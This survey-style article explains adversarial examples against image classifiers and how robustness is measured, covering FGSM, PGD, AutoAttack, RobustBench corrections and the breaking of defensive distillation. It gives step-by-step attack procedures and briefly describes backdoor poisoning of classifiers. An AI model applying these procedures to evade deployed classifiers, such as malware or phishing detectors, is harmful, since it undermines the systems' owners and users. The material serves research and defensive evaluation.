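# Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection in image classifiers: measures, defences and relevance to AI safety

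## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and threat models

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although the correct label has not changed. Most research concerns alterations too small for a person to notice, and networks trained in the ordinary way have almost no resistance to them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range.

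### What an image classifier computes

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Write x for the list and n for its length. A neural network passes x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score z for each class, known as a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

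pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

People read these numbers as probabilities, and the class with the largest one is the label.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on a picture x with correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Training computes the slopes with respect to the weights and nudges the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the slopes with respect to the pixel values, and nudge the picture to raise the loss. Attacks take little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixel values.

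Two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout the field. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so n = 3,072. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528. Early papers also used MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

### The discovery

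Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, trace the earliest instances to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could craft messages to get past linear spam filters. The name and the surprise came with deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an assumption that seemed safe: a network that does well on new photographs ought to be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of each photograph, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. (Biggio and colleagues arrived at a similar gradient-based attack independently in the same year.)

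To test the assumption they looked for the nearest picture to which the network f would give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here r is the change, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. No one knows how to solve this exactly for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the loss for label l plus c times the size of r, using a standard optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS). They searched over c for the smallest change they could find that still produced the label.

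The attack worked on every sample and every network tested. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after they were altered. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps used to store a colour value. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Most small changes are therefore harmless, and the harmful ones lie in particular directions that random sampling almost never hits.

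### How small is small

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier mislabel it. Most later papers instead set a maximum size in advance and look for any change within that limit that has the same effect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and ε is the perturbation budget.

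The distance is nearly always one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out as follows:

- ℓ₀ counts the pixels that have changed, however much each has changed.
- ℓ₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. Every value may move by up to ε, with no limit on how many do.

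The choice of distance measure affects which perturbations count as small. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes all 1,024 pixels and gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74. Turning one black pixel white in the same image gives almost the same ℓ₂ distance, 1.73, but an ℓ∞ distance of 1. A defence against one of these changes does not guarantee protection against the other.

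The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which some papers write as ε = 8. Even smaller changes can cause errors. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of 1/255. The limit can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. They cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier can achieve that against a competent attacker, so the figure reflected a weak attack.

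Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that treats these norms as reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance, though they concede that no distance metric measures it perfectly. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them partly because the definition is precise enough to test. They also think that, although robustness to small norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, a classifier without the first almost certainly lacks the second. This inference is persuasive when the attacker can set pixel values directly, as with an uploaded file, but weaker when the attacker can only hold a printed sign in front of a camera.

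### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, so a perturbation budget is only one part of it. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could edit the network's weights or replace the image altogether.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals using categories from computer security. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, extract private information from it, or violate its integrity by making it produce wrong outputs. Adversarial examples fall under integrity, and using them against a trained model is an evasion attack in this taxonomy. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker.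 A malware author, for example, gains when a malicious program is classified as harmless, but not when a harmless program is classified as malicious.

The NIST taxonomy describes an attacker's capabilities as control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the test inputs, or merely the ability to send queries and read the answers. It also includes limits on the attacker's control over training labels. Evasion requires control of test inputs, and ε sets how much the attacker can change them. Some papers also count computing effort, including *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

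An attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the weights (white-box) to seeing only the model's outputs or working on a substitute model (black-box). Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. These terms are not quite settled. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of attacker knowledge, reserves "no-box" for attacks transferred from a substitute model without access to the target. It also criticises earlier frameworks for saying too little about what attackers know, though this omission mattered little in 2017 and 2018, when the attacker in most papers had full knowledge of the model.

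Researchers still normally test a defence against an attacker with full access to it, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. An attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the stated threat model. For example, an attack with a small ℓ∞ change but an ℓ₂ change above 1.5 may be valuable research, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to ℓ₂ changes up to 1.5.

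Searching for adversarial examples is useful even if there is no real attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find one quickly.

### The two basic attacks

The method of Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

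x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

In practice the attacker does the following.

1. Run the picture x through the network and compute the loss for the correct label y.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Discard the sizes of the slopes and keep only their signs.
4. Add ε to every value with a positive slope and subtract ε from every value with a negative one.
5. Cut off anything that has left the range from 0 to 1.

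The method can ignore the sizes of the gradient's components because the ℓ∞ budget lets each value move by up to ε regardless of the others. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the best attack would move every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted attack instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the desired label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read, the method drove one network to an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

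A deep network's loss is not a straight line, and over a distance of ε the slopes can change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Kurakin and colleagues had already introduced an iterated version of FGSM; the form that became standard is that of Mądry and colleagues:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
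2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back (the Π in the formula): any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to that range.
4. Repeat from step 2, and if necessary start again from another random point.

The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is a little misleading, since the attacker increases the loss rather than reducing it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255. They attacked a network trained on attacked images, which made it fairly resistant and therefore useful for comparing the strength of attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with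 FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The evidence supports this as a working assumption for the networks they examined. They concede that it is not a proof, because there may be isolated points with a far higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

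### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the arithmetic behind these attacks. Suppose its score for a class is w · x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε = 8/255, about 0.0314.

If every move has the same sign as its weight, each contributes 0.0314 × 0.01 to the score and nothing cancels:

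change in score = ε × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, not n:

typical change in score = ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

Both changes are equally large in the ℓ∞ norm and equally hard to see. To get a sense of what they do, let the score be the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, and let the classifier be 70% sure. An aligned change of 0.96 against the cat takes it to 47%, so the label flips. A random change of 0.017 against the cat takes it to 69.6%. (The sum assumes that no pixel is already so close to black or white that it cannot move the full distance.)

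The ratio between the two effects is √n, whatever the size of the weights. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet image. Goodfellow and colleagues made this calculation, writing the aligned change as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. They also applied the aligned change to a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens in MNIST, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, FGSM gives the most damaging change that the budget permits. Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

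### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then altered test images until the first network misclassified all of them. Those images produced an error rate of 26.2% in the second network but only 5.9% in the third, which shared no training data with the first.

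They then increased the average size of the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, and the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the images. The error rates probably rose because the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image only just crosses its boundary between two classes, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. A larger change in the same direction crosses both boundaries. Carlini and Wagner used this effect by building examples that a model gets wrong with high confidence, so that a defended model would also get them wrong.

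Different classifiers also tend to assign the same wrong class to an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on images altered to fool the deep network. When both misclassified an image, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time.

Transfer makes attacks practical without access to the target's weights. The attacker trains a substitute, makes white-box adversarial examples for it and submits them to the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe variants in which the attacker labels the substitute's training data by querying the target, or trains several substitutes and attacks them all together without any queries. They cite the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity as factors in success. Results can also depend heavily on which substitute is used. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues,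 seven steps of PGD on the target itself left 50.0% accuracy, while the same attack on a separately trained copy left 64.2%. On a copy with ordinary training it left 86.0%, barely below the clean figure, so a defence tested only against that substitute would seem to lose almost no accuracy under attack.

### Where adversarial examples end

Classifiers fail in other ways too, and the borders are worth drawing because each kind of failure has its own tests and remedies.

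An ordinary error is a wrong answer to an image that nobody has tampered with. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the network classified the original correctly, while some count any change of label. If a network already labels a truck "car" and an attacker's small change turns the label into "ship", the stricter definition still treats this as an ordinary error, because the network was wrong before the attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every permitted change, counts the truck as a failure under either definition.

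Blur, noise or bad weather can corrupt an image without anyone intending to cause a mistake. An adversarial example can look like a corrupted image, but someone has changed it in order to evade the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing gradients, and these changes are too large to fall within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

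An out-of-distribution image differs in kind from the model's training data, and often none of the available labels is right. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, which gave some class a probability above one half in 93.4% of cases. They then added one gradient step to push the noise towards a chosen class. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes, and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest. The altered images are optimised against the model, as adversarial examples can be, but they count as out-of-distribution inputs because the noise never had a correct label for the change to preserve. Salvatore and colleagues show that a current network still confidently labels some optimised noise "cat".

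Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training pictures and later adds the same pattern to a test picture to trigger the error. In the NIST taxonomy, this is the only attack that needs control of both training and test data. The test picture alone fits the definition of an adversarial example, since somebody altered it on purpose and its correct label is unchanged. The difference is that an adversarial example exploits a flaw left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor relies on a flaw the attacker created. A defender can look for the first kind of flaw with only the finished model and clean pictures, but a test for small changes may never find a backdoor's trigger pattern.

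## Robust accuracy and how it is estimated

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model permits. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a perturbation budget ε, it is

RA(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f gives the label and xᵢ + δ must remain a valid picture. Since δ may be zero, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

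Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every allowed change to each image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks. One successful attack is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on an image, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change. The share of images that survive is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower this bound, but never below the true value.

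Lower bounds on robust accuracy come from certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change alters the label. The two bounds are nearly equal for one small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, where certificates cover 32.24% of the test images and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack. That network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind, so Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds.

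### Combining attacks

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A leaves 600 correct, so it succeeded on 300 of the 900. Attack B leaves 620 correct, so it succeeded on 280. If 220 images fell to both attacks, the number that fell to at least one is

300 + 280 − 220 = 360

which leaves 540 images. Robust accuracy is at most 54%, six points lower than A alone suggests, even though B is the weaker attack. Averaging the two results would give 61%. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported averages of this kind, and Carlini criticised it for doing so.

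The gain from adding B depends on how much its successes overlap with A's. If B had succeeded only on images where A had already succeeded, the bound would have stayed at 60%. With no overlap, it would have dropped to 32%. It is therefore useful to combine attacks that fail for different reasons.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies this principle without manual tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks, and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

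**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** deals with PGD's fixed step size. The best step differs from one model to another, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein also found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations is no sign of a strong attack. Their version adjusts the step as it goes:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range for each pixel value.
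2. Pause at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations the first three come after 22, 41 and 57.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then and the step was not reduced at that checkpoint.
4. After halving, return to the best point found so far and continue from there.

Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly.

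**Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Consider a network that gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 2, where the first class is correct. Softmax turns these into a probability of 88% for the correct class, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply every score by 100. No label changes, but the probability rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The "difference of logits ratio" avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

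DLR = −(z_y − the largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores. The result is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% with the DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR loss that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

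The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas the two PGD attacks search for the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class with a flat surface, then moves towards that surface. It uses gradients of the class scores rather than the loss, so it can still make progress when the loss is saturated.

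**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified, and stops after 5,000 queries. It can therefore test defences whose gradients mislead an attacker, which the next section discusses. Where gradients are reliable, Square Attack is usually weaker than attacks that use them. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.28% for the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack was stronger against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. It left 20.44% accuracy, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for that model.

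Any of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. Croce and Hein measured how far each fell short of the best attack on the same model. The largest shortfall was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the targeted DLR attack. The targeted DLR attack therefore finds most of the adversarial examples on typical models, and the others are useful mainly on unusual ones.

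Croce and colleagues report that a full run takes 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to get misclassified, so a run takes longer on a robust network. Repeating the test with four random seeds changed that network's score by about 0.02 percentage points. Sampling error is much larger, with a standard error of about half a point for a score of 63% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

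### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero for one MNIST defence and from 66.9% to 26.93% for a CIFAR-10 defence. For the one model where it didn't fall, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts of PGD and needed far more computation.

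They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, whose output for the same image can vary from run to run. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to cope with the randomness. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Almost all the errors were overestimates, as one would expect if the original attacks were too weak. The 49 models are not a random sample of the literature, since several research groups did not reply or could not supply a model. Some papers also reported results on only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of about one percentage point, but not 30. The most robust models in the comparison used variants of adversarial training, and several defences with reported record scores were weaker than the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%.

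Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. A low score is conclusive because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but a high score is accurate only if AutoAttack's four attacks found an adversarial example for every image that has one.

### One budget or a whole curve

Each of these scores is for a single value of ε, but a classifier has a robust accuracy at every value. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel image x, with d(x) = 0 if it already mislabels x. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero.

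Two invented models show what a single point on the curve can hide. Each faces the same ten images, and the smallest successful changes, in steps of 1/255, are:

- Model P: 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11
- Model Q: 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

| Budget ε (in steps of 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of P | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
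| Robust accuracy of Q | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

P leads by 40 points at the usual budget of 8/255, but Q leads by 40 points at 12/255. The median of the smallest changes is 9.5 for both models, so it does not distinguish them. If only correctly classified images are counted, the medians become 10 for P and 13 for Q, so a paper that reports a median has to state whether it includes misclassified images. The mean over all ten images, which equals the area under the curve, is 8.8 for P and 9.5 for Q. A user who knows that an attacker is limited to 8/255 should still choose P. If the attacker's limit is unknown, the curve is more informative than any of the summaries.

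Reversals also occur in trained networks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on attacked clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, once with ε = 0.1 and once with ε = 0.2. The network trained at 0.1 was more accurate on clean images (86.0% against 84.4%) but slightly less accurate under PGD with ε = 0.1 (73.0% against 75.3%). Under PGD with ε = 0.2, its accuracy fell to 8.4%, while the other network's was 68.2%.

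### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests one fixed budget at a time, so it cannot produce the whole curve in a single run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose replacing it with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for d(x) directly. Any harmful change these attacks find is at least as large as the smallest one, so the resulting curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε.

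*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's components, but for a single budget. Scionis and colleagues optimised for the whole curve. They ran a pool of attacks on 17 models and, after every ten queries (forward or backward passes through the network), recorded the smallest change each attack had found for each image. An algorithm then repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack brought the largest improvement per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They measured improvement against the "attack frontier", the smallest change that any attack in the pool found for each image.

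The 12,000-query ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on 12 of 13 other models in the ℓ₂ norm and on 10 of 13 in the ℓ∞ norm. This comparison needs some care because AutoAttack produces no curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines.

Accuracy at the leaderboard's own budgets is a more direct test. In ℓ₂, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, by 1.5 points on average. One ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overstated its robustness by at least 4.8 points. In ℓ∞, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. It also needed fewer queries, at most 6,691 on those models. The results give good reason to supplement AutoAttack in ℓ₂, but little reason to replace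 it for the standard ℓ∞ score. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so it lacks the protection that Square Attack offers against misleading gradients.

The curves do cross in practice. At the standard ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of about 70%, compared with 59% for one trained against three norms, but the order reversed at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models, both ImageNet classifiers, that changed places beyond the standard budget. Rankings by AutoAttack changed more over the full range of budgets, with 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifting by at least five places in ℓ₂. When many models have similar accuracy, small differences can shift a model by several places.

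Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing an ε by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defence frontier". For each image, this frontier uses the largest distance measured across all the models compared. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are included. The score also discards the shape of the curve, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones. They advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

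Because these estimates are upper bounds, a short attack can also be enough to reject a weak defence. Extra queries can lower a model's curve but never raise it. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, extending the new defence's test to 12,000 queries cannot reverse the order. A short attack cannot show that a new defence is better, because a curve that is higher after 4,000 queries may fall under a longer attack.

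### The path an attack takes

A robust accuracy score reflects only the outcome of an attack. Durgule asked whether the steps leading to that outcome also contain useful information about robustness. For each network, he recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images and tracked the loss, the agreement between successive gradients and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

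The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss does not reliably indicate a network's robustness. However, he recorded the losses at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising and the evidence for his conclusion is weaker than it looks.

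Durgule's result on gradients is more useful. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. (A value of 1 means that the direction has not changed.) The network with less stable gradients was more robust, so smooth progress by the attack does not in itself indicate strength or weakness. Durgule found that the number of steps before failure separated the networks best. However, that measure partly duplicates ordinary robust accuracy, since the images that survive all 20 steps are exactly those whose classification the attack failed to change. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, and he presents the path measures as a supplement to robust accuracy.

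### RobustBench's rules and corrections

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. For ℓ∞ these are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, where the test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images. The organisers run the evaluation themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, though they may list a model temporarily as "unverified" without the weights. They also exclude classifiers that would defeat standard attacks without necessarily being robust:

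- models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values
- models with random components
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.

Croce and colleagues concede that these restrictions could discourage research on the excluded designs. They justify the restrictions by arguing that no standard test works reliably across such defences, and that each would need its own specially written attack.

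A model can meet the rules and still have an overestimated robust accuracy. The k-winners-take-all model met them, but its published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. A black-box attack should not normally find many adversarial examples that white-box attacks have missed, so the organisers added an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

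For cases like this, the leaderboard has a "best known" column, which gives the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has reached. It ranks entries by this column rather than the AutoAttack score. Three entries in the CIFAR-10 table of 2 April 2026 show why the column matters. Each adds a component to a network that other people had already made robust. MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average in a network's internal features, and the neural ODE defence adds a block based on a differential equation with stable solutions.

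| Entry | AutoAttack score | Best known | Best known for the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Measured by AutoAttack alone, each added component seems to improve the original network, and the larger MeanSparse model would lead the table. Under stronger attacks, all three models have lower robust accuracy than the networks they were built on. For MeanSparse, the evaluators used Auto-PGD and replaced the added operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE defence, they made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the defended one. The table shows the automatic warning for the neural ODE entry but not for MeanSparse, so a score without a warning can still be inaccurate.

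These figures remove the evidence that the added components help. They do not prove that the components do harm, because the last column of the table is also an upper bound, and a similar effort to attack the original networks might lower it. For most entries in the leaderboard, the "best known" figure repeats the AutoAttack score, which can mean either that stronger attacks failed or that nobody has submitted one.

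## Defences that hid the gradient, and attacks fitted to the defence

A gradient attack uses the slope of the classifier's loss to decide how to change an image. Gradient masking makes that slope useless, for example by turning it into a series of flat steps, but leaves adversarial examples within the budget. Attacks such as PGD then fail, and the classifier looks far more robust than it is. To check whether the robustness is real, a tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

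### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early defence that seemed to work very well. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but divide its class scores by a constant T, the "temperature", before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
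3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Classify new images with the second network, without the division.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that the softer labels would reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. On one network, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to below 0.5%, which they attributed to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. In hindsight, this was the defence's flaw, because it hid the gradients from the attack without removing the blind spots.

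A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the division is then removed, the softmax saturates and the gradient rounds to zero, though the predicted labels stay the same. The DLR loss in AutoAttack was later designed to avoid this rounding problem.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid this by dividing the scores by T again before computing gradients. This and two other small changes raised the success rate of the original attack, which alters a few pixels drastically, from 0.45% to 96.4% on distilled MNIST networks. The modified attack changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 45 on an ordinary network, where it succeeded on 86% of images. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

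Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distilled networks also resisted FGSM, the one-step attack. In their longer paper of the same year, Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM still fails after the division by T, and say they cannot explain why. The result remains unexplained, but a stronger attack broke the defence.

That stronger attack, now usually called the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t:

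minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

Here the z values are the network's class scores for the altered image. With κ = 0, the second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and a larger κ requires that class to lead by a wider margin. The attack uses the scores before the softmax, so softmax saturation cannot flatten the gradient. It finds the constant c by binary search and writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser never has to clip it. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the second term and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst.

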